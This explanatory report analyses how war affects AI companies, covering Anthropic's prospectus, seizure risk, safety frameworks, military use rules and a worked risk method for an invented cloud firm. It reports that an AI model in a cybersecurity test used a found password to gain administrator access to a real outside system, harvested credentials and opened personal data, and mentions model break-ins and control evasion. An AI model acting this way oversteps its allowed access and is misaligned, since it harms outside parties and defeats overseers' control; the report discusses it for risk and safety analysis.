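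Commentators disagree about how frank the document is. Mills calls its warnings the "wildest IPO risk factors in history", while Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentions the possible extinction of humanity only briefly and plays down the danger. They are using different standards, since the document is extreme compared with other companies' filings, but Anthropic's leaders have often been blunter elsewhere. Nolan notes that Dario Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

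In *Anthropic's prospectus*, written for the charity Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) argues that Anthropic's admissions about the limits of safeguards and human oversight raise troubling questions for warfare. Mills reports one such admission, that AI agents may work faster than human reviewers can check their work. An army that used the same models to produce thousands of target recommendations would face the same shortage of reviewers and have less time to correct mistakes.

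### Why a listed risk can be very unlikely

Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company if its registration statement was false or misleading about something important. They don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. When an event is uncertain, courts decide whether it was important by considering both how likely it was and how large its effects would be, so a company may have to disclose even a remote catastrophe. Investors who lose money have a much weaker case if the company clearly warned them of the risk.

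This gives lawyers a strong reason to include almost every risk. Suppose a paragraph about a danger costs a company $10,000 to write and would save it $1 billion in lawsuits if the danger came true. The paragraph is worth including if the chance of that happening is greater than 1 in 100,000, so a reader of the filing learns only that the lawyers thought the chance might be above that level. The Securities and Exchange Commission does not check the odds. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus has the standard notice that no regulator has passed judgement on the document's accuracy or adequacy.

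Amazon's annual report for 2024 listed armed hostilities among the things that could interrupt its computer systems, along with extreme weather, computer viruses and energy shortages. Just over a year later, Iranian drones hit its data centres in the United Arab Emirates. The warning was correct, but it gave no places or probabilities, so it would not have helped a customer in Dubai decide whether to pay for a backup in Europe. Nvidia's report of February 2025 was more specific. It named Taiwan and South Korea as places on which its supplies depended, so an investor could at least compare its suppliers' locations with those of other companies' suppliers.

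A risk warning gives a company less legal protection if the risk has already materialized. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook for describing the misuse of personal data as a possibility when it had already happened. Companies therefore have a legal reason to report real incidents, and these are often the most informative part of a filing. Mills reports that Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that one model had used a password it found during a cybersecurity test to gain administrator access to a real outside system. The model then collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. An investor can learn more about the chance of an unintended attack on a foreign network from this incident than from general warnings about what AI could do.

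### When a government takes control

The filing also describes a real case in which government restrictions abruptly cut off access to AI models. In June 2026, according to Zhou, the US Commerce Department imposed worldwide export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic suspended access for all customers and restored it after the department lifted the restrictions. The company warned that this could happen again, last longer or affect other models.

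That happened without a war, but a government at war would have more reason to do it. A business in another country could lose its AI supplier because of a decision in Washington, even if every data centre was intact. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company also warns it could face "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its views on safety. This warning is more than a formality because of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

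The government might go further and take over the company. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, thinks the prospectus may omit this risk, although a heading in Nolan's article includes the words "possible nationalization". The US Constitution allows the government to take private property if it pays fair compensation. In Porcaro's example, a company has 100 million shares worth $2 each. Buying them all would cost $200 million, but buying 51%, which is enough for control, would cost $102 million.

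Porcaro suggests that the government could take control of Anthropic for much less than the $1.4 trillion at which the company hopes the market will value it. The government could seize only the shares that carry control, which give their holders no claim on the profits. A trust has a special class of share that lets it choose most of the board, and the founders' company will have a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. One possible trigger for a seizure is a new war that removes the government's restraint.

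Porcaro thinks the US government is unlikely to seize an AI company soon, and expects that if it did, shareholders would sue and engineers might leave. The precedents are mixed on whether a war would be enough to justify a seizure. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so without Congress. But in 1917 the government took over the railways under a law Congress had passed the year before. A president who wanted to seize an AI company in wartime would therefore have a much stronger legal case with Congress's support.

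### What developers test for

A company's disclosures to investors cover dangers to the company, while its frontier safety framework covers dangers it may create for others. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that when a departing researcher accused Anthropic of "gambling with our lives", the company pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology and to its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sets out when the company should slow development or strengthen its safeguards.

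In most such frameworks, the developer chooses a danger, sets the level of ability at which a model would make that danger much worse, and tests each new model against that threshold. If a model reaches it, the developer must add protections before releasing the model, or sometimes before developing it further. The European Union and California have written similar lists of dangers into their rules.

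| Document | Dangers it covers | Closest link to war between states |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025 version) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automated AI research | Help for a state's weapons programme |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Cyberattacks |
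| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment | Manipulation in high-stakes settings |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | Manipulation of important decision-makers |
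| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Expert help with weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks and serious crimes by a model without meaningful oversight; a model evading control | Attacks by a model acting alone |

None of the documents in the table lists conflict between states or military escalation as a danger to test for. Developers revise them often, and Anthropic issued a new version of its policy in February 2026.

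This is because the thresholds are based on what a model can do. OpenAI calls a model's ability "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and "Critical" if it could open up entirely new ones. It requires safeguards before release for "High" and during development for "Critical". Anthropic's lower threshold for weapons is a model that significantly helps someone with a basic technical education to make one. Its higher threshold is a model that greatly helps a moderately well-funded state programme, but this covers only whether the state could build the weapon, not whether it would then go to war.

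The EU's category of harmful manipulation mentions high-stakes decision-makers, but it is aimed at models that people can use to distort beliefs or behaviour, for example through deception. It would not clearly cover the case Yarhi-Milo fears, in which a model tells a president what the president already thinks. Companies that sign the code must also look for other large-scale risks, including risks to public security, so a company could add escalation on its own initiative. But the EU's AI Act, on which the code is based, does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

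California's law requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one of the ways listed in the table. A flash war might qualify if a model attacked people without meaningful oversight. An attack that a leader ordered on a model's advice probably would not, because a person made the decision. The law also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so it largely doesn't cover how American forces use AI.

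### Should developers test for escalation?

Under its published criteria, OpenAI closely tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. Applying these five criteria to military escalation shows where the arguments for and against tracking it differ.

Escalation easily meets the plausibility criterion, because the false report about the Chinese ship showed a believable route from a chatbot's error to an armed confrontation. It also meets the severity criterion, which OpenAI sets at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A war between major powers would exceed that. A nuclear exchange would be irremediable, but most crises are not, because governments can still step back after a first clash.

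Measuring how often a model recommends a nuclear strike is possible but harder than it seems. If a model never recommends one in 3,000 independent answers, a tester can be about 95% confident that the true rate on such questions is below 0.1%. Developers could easily run a test this large, since Jensen and colleagues collected an average of about 47,500 answers per model for their benchmark. But the result would hold only for similar questions. GPT-5.2 hardly ever recommended nuclear use in that benchmark but nearly always launched in Touchent's game. A developer that chose the questions could make its model pass or fail almost any threshold, so an outside body would have to choose them.

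Escalation most clearly fails the "net new" condition, which requires that the harm could not have happened in the same way without advanced AI. Governments have always been able to start wars by mistake, whereas a chemistry student could not previously make a biological weapon. The condition is a sensible way to find dangers that a model makes possible, but it excludes those that AI only makes more common. For example, it would exclude a rise in the yearly chance of war from 2.0% to 2.4%, although that rise might cause more deaths than some of the dangers that meet the condition.

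Developers also have reason to leave escalation out of these documents because it depends on governments and is hard to trace to a model. Amodei did not know whether Claude had played any part in the Minab strike, and a company can hardly promise to prevent harm it cannot detect. But a biological attack also depends on someone's choice, and developers deal with that by testing what the model can do, without trying to predict what a particular user will choose. The bigger difference is that the user in a military crisis may be a lawful customer, and often the developer's own government, so the developer cannot simply refuse to help as it would with a terrorist.

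A developer could start without setting a threshold that blocks release. OpenAI already has a category for dangers that need research but do not meet all its conditions. It could put crisis advice there, run the same scenarios on every new model and publish the results. Developers can also fix some faults directly. None of the models in Payne's games told its opponent that an escalation had been accidental, and a developer could train a model to suggest doing so without taking a position on when a country should fight.

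### Rules for military customers

Usage policies apply to governments more directly. Anthropic's general rules forbid customers to use Claude to design weapons. In June 2024 it announced exceptions that allow selected government agencies to use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence analysis, including warning of military activity early enough for diplomats to prevent it. The company treated preventing conflict as a reason to allow government use, but it kept other limits, which later led to its dispute with the Pentagon.

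OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024. Its October 2025 policy still prohibits using its models to develop or use weapons, and requires the company's approval for national security work. When OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to supply the Pentagon's classified networks, it announced that its technology must not direct autonomous weapons, carry out mass domestic surveillance or make high-stakes automated decisions.

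Limits on autonomous weapons could reduce the danger of a flash war, if a company can enforce them, but they have much less effect on the other routes to war. A government could follow all these rules and still use a model to plan an invasion, judge whether a rival would back down, or write an intelligence report about a ship's cargo, because a person would make the final decision in each case.

There is a good argument for not going further. In a democracy, elected leaders answer to voters for the decision to go to war, and few people would want a software supplier to be able to veto it. But a company can set conditions on how a customer uses its AI's advice without judging the customer's foreign policy. For example, it could require intelligence agencies to label AI-written text and keep the original evidence attached, which might have stopped the report about the Chinese ship much sooner.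 Even that would be hard to enforce on a classified network, where the supplier may see little of what users do.

A separate problem is that foreign governments may get access to AI models without permission. Zhou reports that Anthropic warns of regulation and lost business that could follow if it fails, or seems to fail, to keep foreign state actors from misusing its models. Anthropic also says that its controls have not always worked and that it has itself reported some breaches of export rules to the authorities.

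### OpenAI's paper on international security

OpenAI has examined relations between states more closely in research than in its safety framework. Pruet and colleagues argue that dealing with AI's geopolitical effects will be at least as important for humanity as managing cyber and biological risks. OpenAI's framework covers those risks but not geopolitical ones.

The paper covers three pathways: changes in deterrence and the use of force, in the resources that make a country powerful, and in how well states understand their rivals. For each, Pruet and colleagues list questions that AI developers could help answer, including when AI will speed up military science, whether computing power will become a decisive resource for states, and what would let AI surpass people at strategy and negotiation. The answer on computing power could affect whether a state tries to act before a rival pulls ahead,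 while better negotiation could improve diplomacy.

Suppose, for example, that AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040, the technology would reach the level otherwise expected in 2130. The United States is building twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles for decades. Sensing technology in 2040 would be about fifty years ahead of what their designers could expect at the end of the submarines' service. That could undermine second-strike capability before the last one went on its first patrol.

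The tenfold figure is an assumption, and a navy would still have to build the sensors and protect them. The example is most useful for showing that a government that plans a submarine over half a century cannot easily respond to a scientific surprise within ten years.

The national security leaders whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed also raised more immediate concerns, warning that AI could shorten decision times, make war politically easier, and help governments manipulate their own people into supporting it. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, thought the military effect would depend mostly on whether armed forces could absorb the technology. Another expert said, "We don't have an information gap, we have a visceral belief gap". Some interviewees supported letting leaders try the systems in safe settings. This could help leaders spot errors, but it could also convince them of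 AI's power, and in RAND's analysis leaders who are convinced of it are the most likely to attack.

### Safety teams and auditors

Companies mostly write and apply these rules themselves. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is meant to add outside checks. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

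Those standards will probably determine whether the auditors look at anything related to war. An auditor who only checked that a developer had followed a framework like those in the table would have no reason to ask about escalation. Four of the six companies signed agreements in May to supply AI to the Pentagon's classified networks, and the government may not want a private auditor to question how its armed forces use those systems.

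Auditors could more easily check the parts of the problem inside the companies. They could find out whether a developer's cybersecurity tests are really cut off from the internet, how quickly staff would notice a model breaking into a foreign network, and whom staff would call. These checks don't require access to military secrets, and the break-ins of 2026 have shown that they are needed.

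## How could a company assess its own exposure?

Auditors can check a developer's safeguards, but a company has to work out for itself what a war would cost it. The cost depends on where its buildings are, who supplies it, who pays it and how much cash it could raise in a bad month.

Companies can build a workable method from tools that risk managers, insurers and banks already use. The most general is *Risk management* (2018), a guide from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) better known as ISO 31000. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". A company first decides how much risk it can accept. It then identifies and analyses its risks, compares them with that limit, acts on the ones that exceed it and keeps checking. The guide is meant to suit any organisation, so it doesn't cover war specifically. ISO notes that nobody can be certified against the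 guide, so outsiders can learn very little from a company's claim to follow it.

Applied to war, the process comes down to seven steps:

1. Choose a few conflicts that would hurt the company in different ways.
2. List the sites, suppliers, customers and staff that each conflict would affect.
3. Estimate the loss if the conflict happens.
4. Mark the losses that would arrive together.
5. Put a range on the yearly probability.
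6. Choose warning signs that staff can actually observe.
7. Decide in advance what to do when each sign appears.

AI matters in these steps only if it changes an answer, for example because the company depends on AI chips or sells AI models to an army.

### Choosing the conflicts

Most companies would start by imagining a conflict and working out how it would affect them. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, published such a scenario with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies (Lloyd's, 2024). An invented conflict wrecks infrastructure, closes shipping routes and brings sanctions that force countries to find new trading partners. The world economy loses $7.8 trillion over five years in the mildest version and $50 trillion in the worst.

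The headline figure of $14.5 trillion is a probability-weighted average of three versions of the scenario. The average is low enough that the worst version can have a probability of at most about 16%. A company that planned for the headline figure would be preparing for less than a third of the worst loss, so it should work through at least a mild version and a severe one. In its notes on method, Lloyd's presents scenarios as a way to help people think about plausible futures, not as predictions.

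ECB Banking Supervision's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* describes how, in 2026, 110 banks had to work backwards from a fixed loss to geopolitical events that would cause it. The loss was a fall of three percentage points in a bank's main capital ratio, which compares its own funds with its risk-weighted assets. For a bank with €100 billion of such assets, that is roughly €3 billion. About a quarter of the banks included a conflict in the Middle East, while others chose a wider war in Ukraine or tension in the Taiwan Strait.

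Starting from the loss and working back to its causes makes a company look for its own weak points. A manufacturer could ask what would make it run out of cash within six months, and might find that the closure of a single port or the failure of a payroll provider would be enough. The method also tests the company's model. If only an implausibly extreme scenario produces the loss, either the company is very safe or its model barely reacts to shocks. The supervisors were worried about the second possibility.

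Eighty-six of the 110 banks listed cyberattacks among the operational problems they might face, 44 listed failures at outside suppliers, and only 10 listed damage to physical assets. Leaving out physical damage may be reasonable for a bank in Madrid, but damage to a supplier's assets can also disrupt a bank. When drones hit Amazon's data centres in the Emirates, Amazon suffered the physical damage, and local banks experienced it as a supplier's failure. A company's list therefore has to include the places where its suppliers work and, ideally, where their suppliers work.

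### An invented cloud company

Suppose a cloud company has data centres in several countries, including Taiwan, and puts the yearly chance of a war over the island at 2%. Its staff estimate that the war would cost the company $220 million in rebuilding, $150 million in lost fees and $36 million to move customers elsewhere, for a total of $406 million. Multiplying that total by 2% gives an average loss of about $8 million a year. In Lloyd's terms, $406 million is the conditional loss, which assumes that the war has happened, and $8 million is the expected loss.

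The purchasing department then points out that the company has sold $2 billion of AI computing that it can deliver only if new processors keep arriving from Taiwan. The company has already paid for the buildings and the power, so a war would cost it the full $2 billion. This raises the loss from a single war to $2.4 billion and the average loss to about $48 million a year.

The main danger for the company is taking both losses in the same year, and the $48 million average doesn't show how likely that is. If two unrelated events caused the losses, each with a 2% yearly chance, the average would be the same, but both would strike in the same year only about once in 2,500 years. Because one war causes both, the company should expect them together about once in 50 years, which gives an 18% chance over a decade.

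Say the company has $1.5 billion in cash and a bank's promise to lend it another $700 million. It could survive either loss alone, but not both. ISO's guide briefly addresses this, saying that a company setting its limits should consider its capacity and how it will treat combinations of risks.

The joint loss also gives the company a reason to buy protection that the regional loss alone would not justify. For $10 million a year, it could keep working copies of its Taiwanese customers' systems in another country. This backup would cut the loss in the region from $406 million to $150 million, and the joint loss to $2.15 billion, which is just within the $2.2 billion the company can raise. It would save only $5.1 million a year on average, and the regional manager would probably refuse it because the company can afford to lose $406 million.

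An error of 3% in the $2 billion would wipe out that $50 million margin. The bank's promise may also be less reliable in a war. The Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026) tests a hypothetical geopolitical shock that causes a shortage of technology hardware. British technology companies lose 20% of their revenue and half their share price by the second year, AI development slows, and riskier companies pay about 18% to borrow. The cloud company would be trying to borrow in those conditions. After the war on Iran began, the central bank warned that trouble could arise at the same time in government debt, private lending and the share prices of American technology giants, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says Iran War Has Boosted Threats to Financial Stability* (2026).

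The European banks' rescue plans had a similar weakness. About 40% of the banks planned to sell loans or other assets and 22% to raise new capital, and ECB Banking Supervision warned that such measures work less well when many banks try them at once. It also did not let the banks count on any new government support. The cloud company should not count on it either, and should check whether its lender could withdraw the $700 million in a war.

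### When the probability is a guess

Nobody knows whether the yearly chance of war is 2%. ISO's guide says that highly uncertain events are hard to quantify and recommends combining several techniques. A company can also ask how likely the war would have to be to justify a precaution.

Bankruptcy would destroy more than the $2.4 billion already counted, because the company's healthy regions would also lose customers and staff. The table shows how large this further damage would have to be to justify the $10 million backup, assuming the backup prevents bankruptcy.

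| Yearly chance of war | Average yearly saving before counting bankruptcy | Further damage from bankruptcy that would justify the backup |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $1.3 million | $1.74 billion |
| 2% | $5.1 million | $244 million |
| 4% | $10.2 million | None |

If bankruptcy would destroy a further $3 billion, the backup is worth buying whenever the chance of war exceeds about 0.3% a year. Directors who disagree about whether the chance is 1% or 4% can still agree to buy it. If AI raised the chance from 2.0% to 2.4%, the average loss would rise from $48 million to $58 million, but the backup would still be worth buying. A company can therefore prepare sensibly without working out how much AI adds to the risk of war.

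This method fails for precautions that are worth taking at some plausible probabilities but not at others. Closing the Taiwanese region altogether might make sense if the probability is 4% but be a costly mistake if it is 0.5%. The company's directors should at least know when a decision depends on a guess like this.

### What a geopolitical risk index measures

Some companies would rather take the probability from a published index. *Measuring Geopolitical Risk* (Caldara and Iacoviello, 2022) describes the best known, the Geopolitical Risk index, which is based on newspaper articles. A program searches ten American, British and Canadian newspapers for combinations of words, such as "war" within two words of "threat", and leaves out articles that contain words such as "movie" or "anniversary". The index is the share of all articles that match, scaled so that its average from 1985 to 2019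 is 100. A longer version, based on three American newspapers, goes back to 1900.

The index therefore measures how much certain newspapers write about war, terrorism and international tension, and does not give the probability of any event. Caldara and Iacoviello call the word "risk" a bit of a misnomer, because the index also rises when a war has already begun. They publish separate series for threats and for acts, and a company looking for early warning should use the threats series.

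Even that series gives poor warning of war. It reached 316 in September 1938, a year before the Second World War, and 377 in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, which ended without a war. The First World War seems to have surprised the newspapers almost completely. The index can also miss changes that unfold over many years, such as the decline of communism in eastern Europe, so it might also miss a slow shift in AI capabilities.

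Caldara and Iacoviello's index of geopolitical risk, which is based on newspaper coverage, is useful for comparing places and periods. They update the monthly figures regularly and publish indices for 44 countries. A company could check whether coverage of risks involving Taiwan is unusually high compared with the past decade, or whether its own sales fell after earlier spikes in the index. The results can depend on where the newspapers are published. In *Geopolitical Risk in the Euro Area*, Bondarenko, Kang and colleagues (2025) point out that most such measures reflect an American perspective, and build one from local European papers instead.

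A newer version replaces the word search with a language model. Iacoviello and Tong (2026), in *The AI-GPR Index*, had GPT-4o-mini score the beginnings of 4.6 million articles from 0 to 1 for the risk they described. The model can tell a war from a "war on inflation" and can recognise a military standoff that the word list would miss. Iacoviello and Tong admit that it is also harder to audit than a word list, because nobody can fully trace why a model gave an article 0.6. Both versions measure what journalists write, so neither would reflect a secret military decision.

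### Warning signs and what to do at each

Some precautions cost too much to keep up for years but are worth taking for a few months. If the cloud company borrowed the promised $700 million now and held it, it would have the money in a war, but the interest might cost it a net $21 million a year. It would do better to wait for a sign of danger before borrowing.

Suppose a warning sign appears in 10% of years and comes before 80% of wars. If the average chance of war is 2% a year, the chance in a year with the sign is 0.02 × 0.8 / 0.1, or 16%. Borrowing only in those years costs an average of $2.1 million a year. But about five alarms in six will be false, and a fifth of wars will come without one. Unless the directors accept this beforehand, they will probably stop responding after the second false alarm.

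The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* advises governments to tie warning indicators about AI to particular decisions, so that they can respond faster when something changes. A company can tie signs of war to its own decisions in the same way. The cloud company's list might look like this:

| Sign | Action |
|---|---|
| Insurers sharply raise the price of war cover in Taiwan | Test a full restart from the copies abroad |
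| Several governments tell their citizens to leave | Borrow the $700 million and help staff who want to go |
| China begins stopping ships bound for Taiwan | Move customers to other regions and reserve spare chips for hospitals and other critical users |

Each sign is public and hard to misread, and a named manager should be able to act on it without calling a meeting. If a sign were as vague as "tensions rise", staff would argue about whether it had happened.

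A company needs to deal with legal obstacles to moving its data before any sign of war appears. Ukraine banned government bodies from keeping their data in the public cloud until about a week before Russia invaded in February 2022. The change came just early enough for ministries to move their records out of range. In March 2026, the customers in the Emirates who had to keep their data inside the country could not do this.

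### How a developer could contribute less to a conflict

An AI developer can use the same process to examine what its products might do to others, though the measures differ and few have been properly tested.

A company can most easily start by testing the advice its model gives in a crisis. Outside researchers have run several such tests, and the results vary widely with the wording, but no leading developer is known to publish one with every release. A developer would need to keep the scenarios fixed and use enough of them. It would need about 2,300 independent answers from each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in nuclear recommendations from 1% to 2%, which would cost little. The Federation of American Scientists says evaluators should examine systems as people actually use them. For a military customer, that means including the customer's own instructions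 and documents in the test.

Developers have tried setting conditions for military customers, but Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer over its limits, and Google apparently accepted wording that it cannot enforce. If developers all set the same conditions, a government would find it harder to replace them, but competitors that agree on terms of sale may break antitrust law. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) recommends that the US government clarify when AI companies may coordinate on safety. That guidance might allow shared conditions, but the government would be writing guidance that lets suppliers restrict its own use of AI.

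A supplier could also require human checks on intelligence reports that its model helps to write. No developer is known to have put this in a contract. The Federation of American Scientists considers a human in the loop meaningful only if that person can exercise judgement, so the contract should require more than a person's signature on the report.

An agency can measure how well its checks work by planting errors. Airports test screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. If an agency planted 20 false reports and its checkers caught 12, the catch rate would be 60%, though with so few reports the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. The agency would have to withdraw the planted reports before anyone acted on them. The supplier would probably never see the results, but it could make this test a condition of the contract.

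Incident reporting has gone further. Anthropic published an account of its models' break-ins during tests, and California's SB 53 now requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Most of the incidents it covers involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so the law might not apply if a model broke into a foreign ministry's server but did no damage. Fifteen days would also be far too long in a crisis. CNAS proposes requiring companies to report severe misuse and misalignment to the government, especially when they use models internally, where outsiders are unlikely to spot a problem.

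Cybersecurity offers a precedent for companies contacting governments directly. Hours before the invasion of Ukraine, Microsoft detected new destructive malware aimed at Ukrainian networks and immediately told the Ukrainian government. An AI developer might have the harder task of telling a hostile government that the developer's own model has broken into a network in that country. No company is known to have tried this. The developer would need its own government's permission in advance, since a call to Beijing about a compromised network could break the law or look like espionage. The planned US–China alert channel could carry such a message.

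### Why companies undercount harm to others

Suppose a developer could spend $1 million a year on better checks and reduce the yearly chance of a war over Taiwan by one in 100,000. Bloomberg estimated that such a war would cost the world $10 trillion, which would make the reduction worth $100 million a year to the world. If the developer would lose $2.4 billion in the war, the reduction is worth only $24,000 a year to it, so it would have no reason to spend the money if it counted only its own losses.

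Economists call a harm that falls on outsiders an externality. CNAS applies this idea to AI and national security, and suggests making developers bear more of the cost through clearer legal liability, insurance, disclosure and government purchasing. Liability and insurance are reasonable remedies for a cyberattack or a faulty product, but they suit war badly. A court could hardly establish that a model's advice caused an invasion, no developer could pay for the damage, and insurers usually exclude war.

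Government purchasing looks more promising because CNAS expects government customers to be more cautious than consumers, but the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is less encouraging. A government that buys carefully when errors would hurt its own forces may still be careless when they would hurt another country.

ISO's guide tells companies to consider more than economics, including their voluntary commitments and the views of people their decisions affect, but it lets each company decide how much weight to give these. Developers may still act out of conscience, to keep their staff or to avoid regulation. But an exposure assessment alone, even one done well, gives them almost no reason to act.

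### Losses that no company can cover

In the worst version of the Lloyd's scenario, the world loses $50 trillion. Hoffman reports that specialist war insurers had lost an estimated $750 million on the war in Ukraine after four years. The loss in even the mildest version of the scenario is about 10,000 times as large, though this is a rough comparison between total losses and insured ones. The companies and households that suffered the damage would bear most of the losses themselves.

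Lloyd's suggests several kinds of insurance that could help with part of the loss. Contingent business interruption insurance, for example, pays when disruption at a supplier or customer stops the policyholder's own work. The cloud company would need to check whether such a policy still applies if a war causes the supplier's disruption. It should also ask how many other customers its insurer has promised to pay for losses from the same war.

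The method works best for wars that a company could survive with preparation, such as a regional conflict, a blockade lasting some months or an attack on a few sites. A nuclear war between major powers might also destroy the company's backup in another country, its customers and its banks, so a precise estimate of the loss would not be useful. The company should record that it could not absorb the loss, as ISO's guide recommends for risks that a company cannot treat, and focus on the smaller wars and on doing what it can to avoid contributing to a large one.
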